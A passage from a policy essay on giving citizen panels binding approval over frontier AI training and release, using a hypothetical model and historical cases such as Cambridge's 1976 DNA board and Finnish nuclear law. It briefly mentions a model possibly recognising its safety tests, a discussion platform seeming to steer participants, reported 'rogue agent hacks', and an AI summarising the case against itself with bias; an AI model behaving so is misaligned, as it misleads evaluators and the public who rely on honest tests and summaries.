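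Another problem, raised by the philosopher Cristina Lafont in *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020), is that members who have studied a subject no longer think like everyone else, so other citizens cannot assume that the panel decided as they would have. This objection gets stronger as the panel learns more. Publishing the panel's reasons would help by letting outsiders see which facts changed members' minds, but it wouldn't remove the problem.

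Organisers could measure deference to experts directly. They could give two panels the same practice file but different experts. If the panels reached opposite decisions, the choice of experts probably decided the outcome. Organisers could also plant a serious error in a practice file and see how many members found it. A trial like this would risk little compared with giving an untested panel a veto over Heron.

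### Questions of value and questions of skill

At each approval point, the panel must combine value judgements, which members are as entitled to make as anyone, with technical work that most of them cannot do.

| Approval point | Question for the panel | Judgements of value | Work that needs technical skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | Is this aim worth an uncertain risk? | Whether anyone should build such a model, who would gain, and who would bear the risk | Checking the computing total, the forecast and the security of the weights |
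| First release | Is the measured risk acceptable, and is the measurement sound? | How much expected harm the benefits justify, and who should get access first | Finding out whether the tests drew out the model's full ability, and whether it recognised them |
| Scale-up | Are the observed harms tolerable? | Which harms matter most, and who should have to put up with them | Finding out whether the model caused the harms, how common they are, and whether a substitute would work |

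Before training, panel members can object to the project's aim without a forecast of what Heron will be able to do. But if they are worried about cyberattacks, the decision depends on how good Heron will be at hacking, and they cannot check Larkfield's forecast of that.

The release decision is easier to split. Let $r$ be the loss from a harmful Heron divided by the benefit from a safe one, and let $p$ be the chance that Heron is harmful. The earlier condition for release then becomes

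$$r < \frac{1-p}{p}.$$

If $p$ is 2.4%, the right-hand side is about 40. The panel then has to decide whether a harmful Heron would do more than 40 times as much harm as a safe one would do good. This is still a hard question, but answering it requires no knowledge of software.

Suppose some testers think Heron recognised the test and put $p$ at 5.2%, which lowers the limit to about 18. Whichever testers are right, a panel that thinks the ratio is 10 should approve Heron, and one that thinks it is 60 should refuse. The dispute matters only if the panel's ratio is between 18 and 40. Staff could therefore ask members to estimate the ratio first, and spend hours on the dispute only when it could change the result. Members may find it hard to put deaths, lost jobs and medical advances on a single scale, so their ratio would be rough and might change with the wording of the question.

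At scale-up, members may know things that the technical staff do not. A teacher has seen what pupils do with Heron, and a carer may have noticed a client becoming attached to it. Hayes and colleagues' assembly deliberately built its proposals on young people's own experience of AI. But 57.9% of participants in the 2025 forum spent no time using AI tools for work or school, so a panel could easily have too few members who had seen Heron in use. Personal experience also cannot establish that Heron caused a rise in fraud.

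Value judgments and technical skill are hardest to separate in choosing what to measure. If Larkfield tests hacking and ignores the effects on lonely teenagers, the panel will have no measurement of the harm its members may care about most. The panel should therefore say what it wants measured before testing starts, and the testers should say what they can measure.

### The caseload

Suppose a panel meets for 12 weekends a year and works 12 hours each weekend. That gives it 144 hours, enough for two 60-hour cases or seven 20-hour ones. If new members spend their first two weekends on the basics, 120 hours remain, enough for two long cases or six short ones. Reading a system card like the one for Opus 4.6 once would take more than half the time available for a short case.

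The caseload is the number of decisions an approval point sends to the panel in a year, and public figures for it are poor. There seems to be no public count of training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP in 2026, and outsiders would struggle to make one because companies rarely disclose how much computing they use. The closest substitute is the forecast in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) that about 14 to 16 models a year would use at least a tenth as much computing as the largest run so far.

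Releases are easier to count, though the count here is a minimum. In 2026, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6, GPT-6 Astra, the pair Sol and Luna, and GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview, the pair Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the pair Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro bring the total to ten launches at or near the frontier. The list leaves out Google, several other Claude models, and GPT-6.1 Astra, which would have taken up the panel's time even though OpenAI never released it.

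Nobody appears to count major access changes, and any count would depend on what "major" means. As a rough guide, Anthropic widened or proposed to widen access to its Mythos and Fable models six times between early April and 1 July 2026, including the two steps that restored access after the withdrawal. At that pace, a panel would make 24 decisions a year. That is probably high for one family of models, because the government's order made the period unusually busy, but the panel would also receive applications from other companies.

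| Kind of case | Cases a year | Panels needed at 20 hours each | Panels needed at 60 hours each |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Training runs near the frontier (forecast) | about 15 | 3 | 8 |
| Launches by four developers (minimum) | 10 | 2 | 5 |
| Access changes for one family of models | up to 24 | 4 | 12 |

Some launches were also access changes, so the rows overlap and their totals can't be added together. Even so, one panel could not cover any of the three approval points. Training runs alone would need eight panels of 200 members each, or 1,600 people a year. A country could find that many, but different panels might treat similar models differently, and companies would complain.

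More regular meetings would give a panel some more time to judge cases. Peace Magazine's *Project Save the World’s “AI Risk Inquiry” Final Recommendations* proposes an assembly whose members, chosen by lottery, would be available for several hours every week and serve for no more than two or three years. Four hours a week for 48 weeks would give 192 hours, enough for three long cases or nine short ones. But this schedule would exclude people who cannot give up an evening every week, unless the job paid well.

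AI tools could also save time. At the 2025 forum, software managed the queue of speakers and prompted quiet members, and 56.5% of participants used a chatbot that answered questions from the briefing papers. But such a chatbot would miss anything those papers left out, and 20% of participants felt that the discussion platform sometimes tried to influence their group. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Supercooperation* reports that some participants at a workshop in Seoul in July 2026 warned that an AI interviewer has real power over the result, because it controls which questions are asked and how the answers are reported. A panel that used Heron to summarise the case against Heron could get a biased summary.

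### Deadlines

How often a panel meets may limit it more than the number of hours a case requires. A 60-hour case takes five weekends, so a panel that meets monthly needs four months from its first session to its last. Even a 20-hour case takes two weekends, so it would last a month.

A four-month review before training would be awkward but manageable if Larkfield applied early. It would be much harder at first release, because it would far exceed the 30 days in the American voluntary arrangement and the panel would often be judging a model that the company had already replaced.

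At scale-up, the panel can usually take its time, since people keep the access they already have while it deliberates. If access needs to be cut quickly, someone else must be able to do it. Panels could also meet for eight days close together, as the American assembly did, but members would then need paid leave and would have less time to think between sessions or ask for missing evidence.

### Secrecy

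Before training, most of the secrets are commercial. The application for Heron would show rivals how many chips Larkfield has, what data it uses and when it plans to launch. Panel members do not need most of this information. An inspector could confirm that the chip booking matches the declared total, and the panel could discuss Heron's purpose without knowing what Larkfield pays for electricity.

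At release, some details are dangerous in themselves. If testers got Heron to help with a biological weapon, members need to know how much help it gave and to whom, but they don't need the instructions. A summary can leave the instructions out, but this works only if members can trust it. Two teams of testers who answer to different people could each certify that the summary omits nothing that would change the decision.

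At scale-up, the evidence includes customers' conversations, unrepaired flaws and the names of companies that attackers have broken into. Investigators can remove names from conversations, but a transcript about someone's illness or divorce may still identify them. Statistics would be safer, but a few real cases, used with permission, would help members understand what the harms are like.

The size of the panel matters too. If each member has a 0.5% chance of leaking a secret, the chance that at least one of 200 does so is

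$$1 - 0.995^{200} \approx 63\%.$$

With 12 members it is about 6%. The panel could choose 12 of its members by lottery to read the full file and tell the rest whether the summary is fair. Twelve people cannot represent a country very well, but their task would be to check for omissions, and all 200 would still vote. Members would also have to keep the result secret until it was announced, because anyone who knew of a refusal early could profit by trading Larkfield's shares.

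### Lobbying

Unlike elected politicians, members of a citizen panel don't need donations or seek reelection, and Larkfield doesn't know whom to persuade until the lottery takes place. But the existing panels on AI are poor evidence of how members would stand up to pressure, because they only gave advice and companies had little reason to fight them. A company would have good reason to campaign hard to prevent a veto of a model that costs $1.7 billion to train.

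Before training, that campaign would probably be about jobs, investment and the danger of letting China get ahead. Larkfield would have few allies among the public because Heron's future users do not yet know that they will want it, but people whom Heron might harm would also have few allies. At release, Larkfield could put on impressive demonstrations and bring in patients who hope for a cure. By scale-up, it would have paying customers who could lobby for it, and some panel members might already depend on Heron.

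Companies can also influence a panel by helping to organise it. Meta chose the four countries for the 2023 forum and helped to run it. Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft took part in a November 2025 forum on AI agents with 503 participants from the United States and India, according to Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute. Stanford's methods and the outside advisers offer some protection, and companies have good reasons to ask the public about their products. But for a binding decision, the applicant should not choose the question, the experts or the organiser. For this reason, Zhang recommends public funding for assemblies and independent academic evaluation. A levy on all frontier developers could also raise the money, provided no company could withhold its share after a panel refused approval.

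A panel that sits for a year is easier to lobby than one that meets for a single case, because companies have time to find out who the members are and what they care about. But its members also learn more, and they don't have to repeat the basics for every application. One compromise would be to train a large pool of citizens and draw 200 of them by lottery a few days before each hearing. Larkfield would then have to win over most of the pool to be confident of support from the 200 who decide.

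## Lay and local decisions on other technologies, early and late

Residents, town councils and members of the public have had a say over other risky technologies, some before experiments began and others after a power station had been built.

| Case | When the decision came | Who had a say | How they got their places | Their power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge, Massachusetts, 1976–77 | Before a class of experiments | Eight residents | A city official appointed them | Advice to the elected council, which could bind the universities |
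| SPICE, Britain, 2011 | Before a field test | Five people, mostly specialists | Research funders appointed them | Advice to the funders |
| Nuclear plants, Finland | Before construction | Host municipality, government and Parliament | Voters elected the councillors and Parliament | Each could stop a project |
| GM Nation?, Britain, 2003 | Before farmers could grow the crops commercially | Anyone who took part | Most chose themselves | Advice to the government |
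| Shoreham, New York, 1980s | After construction | County and state governments | Voters elected them | They could refuse to help with emergency planning |

Nobody used a lottery to choose any of these bodies, so none of the cases directly tests a citizen panel. An official who appoints a board can pick calm, respected people who are likely to reach a moderate answer. Elected councillors answer to voters, and a town that hosts a power station can collect tax from it. People who turn up at an open meeting usually care about the subject already.

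The cases are therefore poor evidence of how 200 people chosen by lot would vote. They are more useful for showing what anyone could know at each stage and what was lost by refusing, because both depend more on the timing of a decision than on who makes it.

### Before an experiment

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to splice DNA from one organism into another, usually a bacterium. Some feared they might create a new disease, and in June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) published safety guidelines. These ranked experiments by how securely a laboratory had to contain them, from P1 to P4.

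Harvard wanted to build a P3 laboratory in Cambridge. Science for the People's *Current Opinion* describes two city council hearings, on 23 June and 7 July 1976, that drew overflow audiences. At the second, the council voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on P3 and P4 experiments and set up an Experimentation Review Board. According to Time's *Doomsday*, the mayor had warned that something like a Frankenstein could crawl out of the laboratory. Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology agreed to stop P3 work while the board met.

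The city manager appointed eight residents, none of whom worked on spliced, or recombinant, DNA. They included a nun who worked at a hospital, a structural engineer, a doctor and a former mayor who sold heating oil. They spent roughly 100 hours on the question, heard scientists on both sides, and staged a mock trial in which the two sides could challenge each other. In January 1977 they unanimously recommended that the work go ahead with extra safeguards. The council put this recommendation into law in February, seven months after voting for a three-month pause.

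The new rules were only slightly stricter than the NIH's, as Time reported. The National Library of Medicine gives two of the differences: the committees overseeing the research had to include laboratory technicians, and workers had to have safety training. These additions protected the people who would handle the cultures every day, and someone without a degree in molecular biology could suggest them.

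The board seems to have judged well. No epidemic came out of the laboratories, the NIH relaxed its own guidelines within a few years, and Cambridge became one of the world's main centres of biotechnology. But the absence of an accident is only weak evidence of good judgement. The board also started with rules that specialists had already written, so its members could look for gaps instead of working out the danger from scratch. A panel judging Heron's training run would have no equally settled guidelines.

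The approval also came with continuing oversight. *DNA Panel Hears Advice, Ponders Goals* (Dahl, 1977) reports that by December 1977 a citizens' committee authorised by the council was overseeing the research, and that three members of the old board came to advise it. If the experiments had proved more dangerous than expected, the city would have had people responsible for noticing.

A British panel faced a different problem in 2011, when it had to consider a harmless test of a technology that might be harmful. The SPICE project was studying whether particles high in the atmosphere could cool the Earth by reflecting sunlight. Its engineers wanted to fly a balloon 1 km up and spray water from it through a hose. According to the National Academies slides on the case, people could describe the test as spraying water from a balloon or as the country's first field trial of climate-engineering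 technology.

The research funders appointed an aerospace engineer, an atmospheric scientist, two social scientists and one person from civil society. According to Fondazione Bassetti (2013), the panel had to judge whether the project team had:

1. identified and managed the risks, and shown that they were acceptable;
2. complied with the relevant regulations;
3. communicated the nature and purpose of the project clearly;
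4. described possible applications and impacts, and set up ways to review them;
5. found ways to understand what the public and other interested groups thought.

The panel was broadly satisfied on the first two in June 2011 but wanted more work on the others. The funders postponed the test that September, while environmental groups campaigned against it. Nobody had formally refused permission when the project's leader cancelled the test in May 2012, citing a lack of rules for such research and a patent application that created a possible conflict of interest. The patent application shows that a panel can ask sensible questions and still miss something important about the applicant's motives.

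Researchers also held workshops with members of the public about SPICE. Almost all the participants were willing to let the balloon test go ahead, but very few were comfortable with putting particles into the stratosphere. They could evidently approve an experiment without approving the technology it might lead to. This distinction would be harder to maintain for Heron, because Larkfield could release the model within months of completing the training run, whereas the SPICE engineers would still be a long way from being able to cool the planet after spraying water through a hose.

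### Before construction

Finland has long decided whether it wants a nuclear plant before asking engineers to prove that the plant is safe. Under a 1987 law, a company first needs a "decision in principle" from the government, and Parliament can overturn an approval. The project must be in line with "the overall good of society", a phrase from the opening of the Ministry of Economic Affairs and Employment's *Nuclear Energy Act* (1987). The government cannot approve a project unless the host municipality supports it. Finland's nuclear safety authority makes only a preliminary assessment at this stage, and *Before construction of nuclear facility*, a copy of the authority's guidance, describes the decision as "partly political in nature".

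This is close to what supporters of an early citizen veto want. In one example, the Finnish company Fennovoima assessed the environmental impact of a plant at three possible sites in 2008 and applied for a decision in principle in January 2009. According to Fennovoima (2013), the government approved the application on 6 May 2010 and Parliament confirmed the approval on 1 July, about 18 months after the company applied. The decision was more than a formality, because the government turned down another company, Fortum, that spring.

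According to a 2010 company release, the German energy company E.ON was Fennovoima's expert partner, and Fennovoima had five years to apply for a construction licence. E.ON left in 2012, and Fennovoima turned to Rosatom, the Russian state nuclear company, whose reactor had not been in the original application. Fennovoima had to go back to Parliament, which approved the new plan in December 2014, months after Russia annexed Crimea. In May 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Fennovoima cancelled the contract and withdrew its application to build the plant.

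In 2010, Parliament could not have weighed the risk that eventually ended the project, because Rosatom was not yet part of it. Its approval covered a specific plan, so bringing in a new supplier required a second decision. Parliament approved the project again in 2014, even though it then knew who the supplier was. The second decision gave Parliament a chance to consider better evidence, but did not guarantee that it would act on that evidence.

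Finland is now changing this system. Its parliament, the Eduskunta, passed a new nuclear energy law on 17 June 2026 by 126 votes to 61 (Eduskunta, *Pöytäkirjan asiakohta PTK 69/2026 vp*, 2026). The new law is due to replace the 1987 law on 1 January 2027.

| | 1987 law | New law |
|---|---|---|
| Decision in principle | Government decides, and Parliament can overturn an approval | Government decides, or a ministry for plants of up to 50 megawatts of heat, and Parliament receives only a report on the government's decisions |
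| What the decision covers | A project, including its site | The project in general, without a detailed look at site or technology |
| When the municipality must agree | Before the decision in principle | Before the company can apply for a construction licence |
| Safety evidence by then | A preliminary assessment | Formal statements on the site and the design |

The municipality keeps its veto but uses it later. The text of the new law, Eduskunta's *Eduskunnan vastaus EV 110/2026 vp* (2026), also requires the environmental assessment to be finished by the time the municipality decides. The parliamentary committee that examined the bill explains in Eduskunta's *Valiokunnan mietintö TaVM 21/2026 vp* (2026) that the early decision will no longer take a position on possible sites, so there may be no host municipality to ask at that stage. The committee adds that a municipality can also block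 a plant through its control of local zoning.

Some objected to losing the early veto. Kuntaliitto (2025), the association of Finnish municipalities, wanted the decision in principle to require local support as well whenever the company had already chosen a likely site. In the parliamentary debate, one member argued for keeping the municipality's consent, the preliminary safety review and the environmental assessment at the early stage, because a project with such long-lasting effects needs democratic backing (Eduskunta, *Punkt i protokollet PR 64/2026 rd*, 2026). These objections have merit, since a company that has spent several years on a site will be harder to turn away. But the new law gives a small town much better evidence, and the town still decides before construction starts.

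Nuclear regulators can offer this compromise because engineers can learn a lot about a reactor from its design. Engineers cannot yet learn as much about a frontier model that way, so Larkfield gets most of the good evidence about Heron only after it has spent most of the money.

### Close to market

By 2003, companies had developed genetically modified (GM) crops that they wanted to sell to British farmers, and the government had to decide whether to allow the sales. It first sponsored a public debate, GM Nation?, and promised to take lay views into account along with those of its expert advisers (Horlick-Jones, Walls and colleagues, 2006, *On evaluating the GM Nation?*).

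The organisers held events across the country from 3 June to 18 July 2003. The debate's stated aims, quoted in Gaskell's *Science policy and society* (2004), included reaching people "at the grass roots level". But anyone could come, and many of those who did were already involved. Notes on a meeting in Birmingham list journalists, scientists and campaign groups first among the audience. The debate's chairman conceded that open meetings were bound to attract such an audience and said that he would have to work harder to engage others, according to reports on the first meetings copied on the campaign site GMWatch (*UK GM debate tense start*, 2003).

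More than half of the people who filled in feedback forms said they never wanted GM crops grown in Britain. After the debate, interviewers surveyed 1,363 people, chosen by quotas to match the population. According to Ipsos' *GM Food*, 36% opposed GM food, 13% supported it and 39% neither supported nor opposed it. The questions differed, so the figures are not directly comparable, but people with no firm opinion on GM crops had little reason to attend a meeting about them. Independent evaluators concluded that the debate had overestimated the strength of anti-GM feeling, according to FoodNavigator's *British opposition to GM over-estimated, claims report* (2004).

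The debate gave a partly accurate picture of public opinion. In the survey, 85% thought we don't know enough about the long-term health effects of GM food, and 79% wanted organisations separate from government to regulate it. The organisers had also recruited 77 people with no known involvement in the subject to meet twice in small groups over a fortnight. These groups were closer to a citizen panel than the open meetings, and their members also became more convinced that nobody knew enough about the long-term effects.

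The participants also lacked important evidence, the results of the government's three-year study of how GM crops affected wildlife on working farms. GMWatch's *Most Britons oppose GM crops* (2003) noted in September that these were due the following month, after the debate had finished. The results showed that growing GM beet and oilseed rape was worse for wildlife than growing the ordinary crops, while growing GM maize was better. In March 2004 the government ruled out the beet and oilseed rape and approved the maize with conditions. Bayer, which owned the maize, withdrew it within weeks because it thought the conditions would make it unprofitable.

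The decision followed the field trial results crop by crop, so it is hard to tell whether the debate changed anything. Even the evaluators found the exercise hard to judge, and *Difficulties in evaluating public engagement initiatives* (Rowe, Horlick-Jones and colleagues, 2005) examines why. A panel with a veto would have made its influence easier to see, but in July it would have voted without the best evidence available that year.

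### The case for asking earlier

Experiences like this led some people to argue that the public should have a say much sooner. In *See-through Science*, a pamphlet for the British think tank Demos, Wilsdon and Willis (2004) called for public engagement to move "upstream", to when scientists and funders are still choosing what to work on. They thought debates about risk were too narrow, because people also want to know who will own a new technology, who will benefit from it, and what purposes it will serve. By the time a product is ready for sale, its owner has usually settled these questions.

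Rogers-Hayden and Pidgeon (2007), in *Moving engagement upstream*, add that late engagement may be only token if commercial commitments have already settled the important decisions. GM Nation? fits this description fairly well. Someone who objected to a few companies owning the seeds could not change that in 2003 and could only reject the crops.

Critics reply that the earlier people meet a technology, the more they have to imagine. The philosopher Alfred Nordmann made a version of this argument about nanotechnology in *If and Then* (2007). He argued that people start by saying certain dangers will follow if a device becomes possible, and soon discuss those dangers as though the device existed. Joyce Tait, who studies innovation policy, argued in *Upstream Engagement and the Governance of Science* (2009) that nobody can tell early on which products a line of research will produce, and that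 citizens may think differently once they see them. An early refusal could therefore block products that most people would have welcomed. Soft Machines' *Uncertainties about public engagement* found Demos's own follow-up report much more uncertain in tone than the pamphlet.

The cases support part of each argument. The Cambridge board dealt with experiments planned for an actual laboratory, without trying to predict what biotechnology would become. Its work has held up well. Participants in the SPICE workshops were also able to judge the balloon test separately from its distant purpose. Finland's 2010 decision was about a particular plant, but by 2014 the project's partner, reactor and politics had all changed. The early decisions that lasted best were about what researchers could do next and under what conditions.

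This suggests that an early panel could sensibly rule on how Larkfield must guard Heron, or on whether anyone should attempt such a project at all. Its approval would mean much less if it rested on a description of the finished product. But it is hard to generalise from one good result in Cambridge, where the people were appointed, well briefed and under little commercial pressure.

Deciding later does not solve every problem either. GM Nation? dealt with crops that companies had already developed and farmers had planted in trials, but the organisers still got a distorted picture of public opinion because the people who turned up were unrepresentative.

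### After the money is spent

The Long Island Lighting Company (LILCO) planned its Shoreham nuclear plant in the 1960s and expected it to cost less than $100 million. By the time *IEEE Spectrum* published *Evacuation planning for Lilco's Shoreham plant*, the work had taken 19 years and cost nearly $5 billion. The 820-megawatt plant was ready to run, but LILCO had no approved plan for protecting residents after a serious accident.

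Federal regulators made such plans compulsory after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, so the most difficult question about Shoreham arose after LILCO had built much of the plant. Local governments normally take part in the planning, but Suffolk County, where the plant stood, pulled out in 1982. LILCO urged the county that September to resume joint planning. In a filing kept by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), LILCO complained that the county executive had announced in early 1983, after public hearings, that the island's geography made it impossible to protect the public and that "Shoreham should never operate". Long Island is narrow, and people living east of the plant would have had to drive towards it to reach the mainland.

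New York State later joined the refusal. In January 1986 the county refused to take part in a test of the evacuation plan. By then the dispute had reached the White House, where a lawyer summarised it in a memo (Roberts 1986, in *Shoreham Nuclear Plant*). LILCO wrote a plan that relied on its own staff and carried on. According to the American Nuclear Society's *Showdown at Shoreham*, the plant ran at up to 5% of its power in tests but never supplied electricity commercially.

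The county and the state had no formal veto and failed to stop the licence, which the NRC granted in 1989. But about six weeks earlier, LILCO had agreed to sell the plant to a state agency for one dollar, as the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fission Stories #74* recounts, and the agency dismantled it. An official quoted by the Long Island Press thinks Shoreham would have operated without this deal.

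A similar dispute over the Seabrook plant in New Hampshire ended differently. Part of its evacuation zone lay in Massachusetts, whose government also refused to plan for an accident. The NRC still licensed Seabrook in 1990, nobody bought it to close it, and it has run ever since. Refusing to cooperate was therefore not enough by itself, and New York also had to find a way to pay for closing Shoreham.

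Suffolk County kept refusing despite the money already spent on the plant, but that spending made refusal very expensive. LILCO's customers, many of whom lived in the county, paid for much of the plant through their electricity bills for decades. Estimates of the cost of dismantling it range from about $186 million (Westfair Online) to nearly $1 billion (Union of Concerned Scientists). A large part of the bill had nothing to do with evacuation, since state regulators penalised LILCO $1.4 billion for defective construction and mismanagement.

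Austria has the clearest case of ordinary people refusing a finished plant. In November 1978, voters rejected the nuclear plant at Zwentendorf by 50.5% to 49.5%, and it never opened. The chancellor had hinted that he would resign if he lost, so some people may have been voting against him rather than the plant. Shoreham and Zwentendorf show that people can refuse a finished project, but both plants are famous because such refusals are rare.

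In *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, Arkes and Blumer (1985) measured how past spending affects decisions. They asked people to imagine running an aircraft company that had spent $9 million of a $10 million budget on a plane that radar could not detect. A rival had just started selling a better one. Even so, 85% said they would spend the last million. In another group, which was told nothing about earlier spending, only 17% would spend $1 million on the same inferior plane.

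The effect seems to be stronger for people who made the first decision. In *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976), Staw asked business students to divide research money between parts of an imaginary company. When the part that received the first round of money did badly, students who had chosen it gave it about $13 million of the next $20 million, while students who had inherited someone else's choice gave it a little over $9 million. A release panel with new members might find it easier to refuse Heron than one whose members had approved its training. However, both experiments used imaginary money, and the participants were playing managers rather than judging someone else's project.

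Some of the shift towards approval is reasonable. Suppose a plant costs $5 billion to build, will produce electricity worth $4 billion after running costs, and has an expected accident cost of $1 billion. An early decision-maker should refuse it, because building and running it would lose $2 billion. But once it is built, running it is worth $3 billion more than leaving it idle, so a late decision-maker should approve it, and would not be committing the sunk cost fallacy.

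The same calculation shows how far Heron's panel should move. In the earlier invented figures, training costs 20, a safe Heron brings 100 and a harmful one loses 2,000. Leave out any harm before release and any tests. If $p$ is the chance that Heron is harmful, training it in order to release it is worthwhile when

$$100(1-p) - 2{,}000p > 20, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p < 3.8\%.$$

Once Larkfield has spent the 20, the limit rises to 4.8%, so the money already spent justifies accepting one more percentage point of risk. A panel that would have refused a 4% risk before training but now accepts 10% is giving in to pressure.

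Finland's new law deals with part of this problem through compensation. A nuclear plant must be in the overall interest of society both when the company applies to build it and when it applies to operate it. If the government refuses an operating licence solely because the finished plant no longer meets that test, the state must pay the company reasonable compensation for the direct costs of construction. A company whose plant is unsafe is not entitled to compensation under this rule.

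This is fair to investors who followed the rules and lost money because the government changed its mind. It also makes a late political refusal expensive for taxpayers, which gives the government a good reason to decide whether it wants the plant before anyone builds it. A similar rule for Heron could cost the public about $1.7 billion if a panel refused release over an objection it could have raised before training.

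## Dividing the decision between several points

A panel has the most control over Heron before training but the best evidence after release, so several designs split the decision. One proposal from the first section divides the work into four tasks, with citizens setting limits beforehand and reviewing officials' conduct afterwards.

| Task | Who does it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Decide what society values and how much risk it will bear | Citizens' assembly | This needs careful discussion, and slowness does little harm |
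| Find out what went wrong in a technical incident | Specialists | This needs speed and expertise, and the details may be dangerous to share |
| Respond to an emergency | Officials, within limits that an assembly set earlier | Nobody has time to convene an assembly |
| Judge whether institutions acted properly | Citizens' assembly | Members can compare what officials did with the agreed limits |

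The proposal's example of the first task is the French Citizens' Convention for Climate, whose members turned a long-term emissions target into specific policies while debating who should bear the burden.

This division suits what panels seem to be good at, but an assembly may review a release too late to reverse it. If Larkfield publishes Heron's weights and an assembly later finds that officials should have stopped the release, nobody can recall the copies. The limits also have to be precise, such as a maximum score on a named hacking test, because an instruction to avoid "unacceptable risk to hospitals" would let officials decide almost anything.

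### Separate licences for training and use

*A Narrow Path*, a plan from the campaign group ControlAI, starts with measures that are meant to prevent anyone from developing superintelligence for 20 years. *A Narrow Path* then adds international institutions to keep those measures in place, and finally research on AI that people can control. ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* describes how a national regulator could license the work:

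- A developer needs a training licence for any model above 10²⁵ FLOP, and must present a plan for reducing risks and shutting the model down.
- A data centre or cloud company needs a compute licence if it can perform more than 10¹⁷ operations a second. It must track its chips and know its customers.
- A developer who builds on a licensed model needs an application licence, which is automatic if the application does not significantly improve the model's capabilities.

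Heron is 170 times over the training threshold, and the chips that train it are 2,000 times over the compute threshold. The compute licence gives the regulator a second source of information about a run that Larkfield might not declare. The application licence would spare the regulator thousands of trivial cases, but someone has to decide which improvements are significant. A customer who gives Heron an email account enables it to do more damage without making it more intelligent.

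Some prohibitions apply whatever licences a company holds. For example, AI systems may not improve other AI systems, so Larkfield could not use Heron to build its successor. A safety board could also order a shutdown. But none of the three licences specifically covers the first release, so a panel would still need a rule for it.

The Future of Life Institute sorts systems into risk tiers by how far they combine autonomy, generality and intelligence. It puts OpenAI's o3 in Tier 2 because the model reasons at a human level and is very general. A system's tier determines separate requirements for training and deployment. Before training, the developer might have to register the run or get a safety plan approved. Before deployment, it might have to present a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is safe enough for a given use. The institute also proposes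 a cap on computing, starting at 10²⁷ FLOP, which would rule out Heron altogether.

Before training, Heron's tier would depend on a forecast that could easily be wrong. AIGI (2025), an AI governance group at Oxford, therefore recommends assigning tiers repeatedly, from before pre-training until after deployment, and matching safeguards to the tier each time.

The decision can be divided into too many steps. AI:FAR's *Frontier AI Regulation Blueprint* has six stages, including two during training and an "exclusivity period" before a model enters the public domain. Six stages may be reasonable for a full-time regulator, but a part-time panel could not hold a hearing at each one.

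### What companies require of themselves

Many AI companies divide their safeguards between development and release. Under OpenAI's framework, a model with "High" capability in an area such as hacking needs security controls during development and strong safeguards before release. A model with "Critical" capability, which could create a new kind of severe threat, needs safeguards during development even if OpenAI never plans to release it. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found that twelve companies had published frontier safety policies by December 2025. Nine had set conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development. Amazon and xAI had set conditions for halting deployment but not development.

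Anthropic was among the eight, but in February 2026 it dropped its commitment to halt development if its models outpaced its safety procedures (Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). The company cited a "collective action problem", in which the least careful companies would set the pace if one developer paused while others carried on with weak protections (Engadget, *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge*). The company may well be right, but its decision also shows that a company can remove its own stopping rule when the rule becomes burdensome.

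In August, OpenAI found that its upcoming Astra model posed potentially critical hacking risks. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI had paused some model work and that Anthropic had insisted days earlier that it did not need to slow down. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic had also paused some training by 2 September. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September. These pauses suggest that safeguards during development can lead a company to act before release, but each company decided for itself when to stop and resume.

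Companies also reuse safeguards between similar models. After checking an August update to GPT-5.6 against its thresholds, OpenAI applied the original model's safeguards. A panel could similarly save a lot of time by setting conditions for a class of models and leaving specialists to check each model.

### A design for a panel

Suppose a panel of 200 meets each October to set conditions for a class of training runs, such as all runs between 10²⁶ and 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP that start in the next twelve months. Inspectors check each planned run against these conditions within two weeks. A larger run has to wait for a special sitting or the following October.

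Before each release, two independent teams, chosen by lottery from qualified organisations, test the model. They have 30 days, which is also the maximum in the American voluntary framework. If both find that the model meets the panel's conditions, the company can offer hosted access up to a limit the panel has set, such as a million users. If both find that it doesn't, the company cannot release it.

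The panel itself hears only a few kinds of case, and has 45 days for each.

| Case | Who can call it in | If the panel misses its deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight release | Nobody needs to, because every case goes to the panel | The weights stay private |
| Hosted release on which the two teams disagree | Either team | The company may run a small trial, unless either team thinks even that is too dangerous |
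| Scale-up beyond the panel's limits | Nobody needs to, because every case goes to the panel | Access stays as it is |
| Smaller change that causes concern | The chief inspector, or any 20 panel members | The change goes ahead |
| Refusal that the company disputes | The company | The refusal stands |

Panel members need their own right to call in cases because a change that looks routine to an engineer may worry other people. For example, a version of Heron that acts as a companion for teenagers could pass every hacking test and still worry people. Members could follow planned changes on a public register that describes each one in a paragraph. Rival companies and ministers could send evidence but not call in cases, because a rival would gain from the delay and a minister might want to punish a company.

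The defaults depend mainly on whether anyone can reverse the decision. Nobody can recall published weights, so silence from the panel should never count as permission to publish them. Silence could count as permission for a small hosted trial, because Larkfield can end it. The review period should start only when the file is complete, or Larkfield could hand over the most awkward documents on day 44. If the panel misses more than one deadline in a year, the organisers should have to draw a second panel from a trained reserve.

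Emergencies need a full-time official, so the chief inspector could halt training, internal use or public access at once, for up to 30 days. Within two days, the inspector would have to publish what the danger was and what the company must do to end the halt. Anthropic's customers had no such explanation in June 2026, when the government's order made the company switch off Fable 5. Only the panel could extend a halt beyond 30 days. If it could not meet in time, a judge would decide whether the halt should continue until the panel met. Larkfield could stop its own model at any time without asking anyone. Each October, the panel would review every halt and any incident in which the inspector could have acted but did not.

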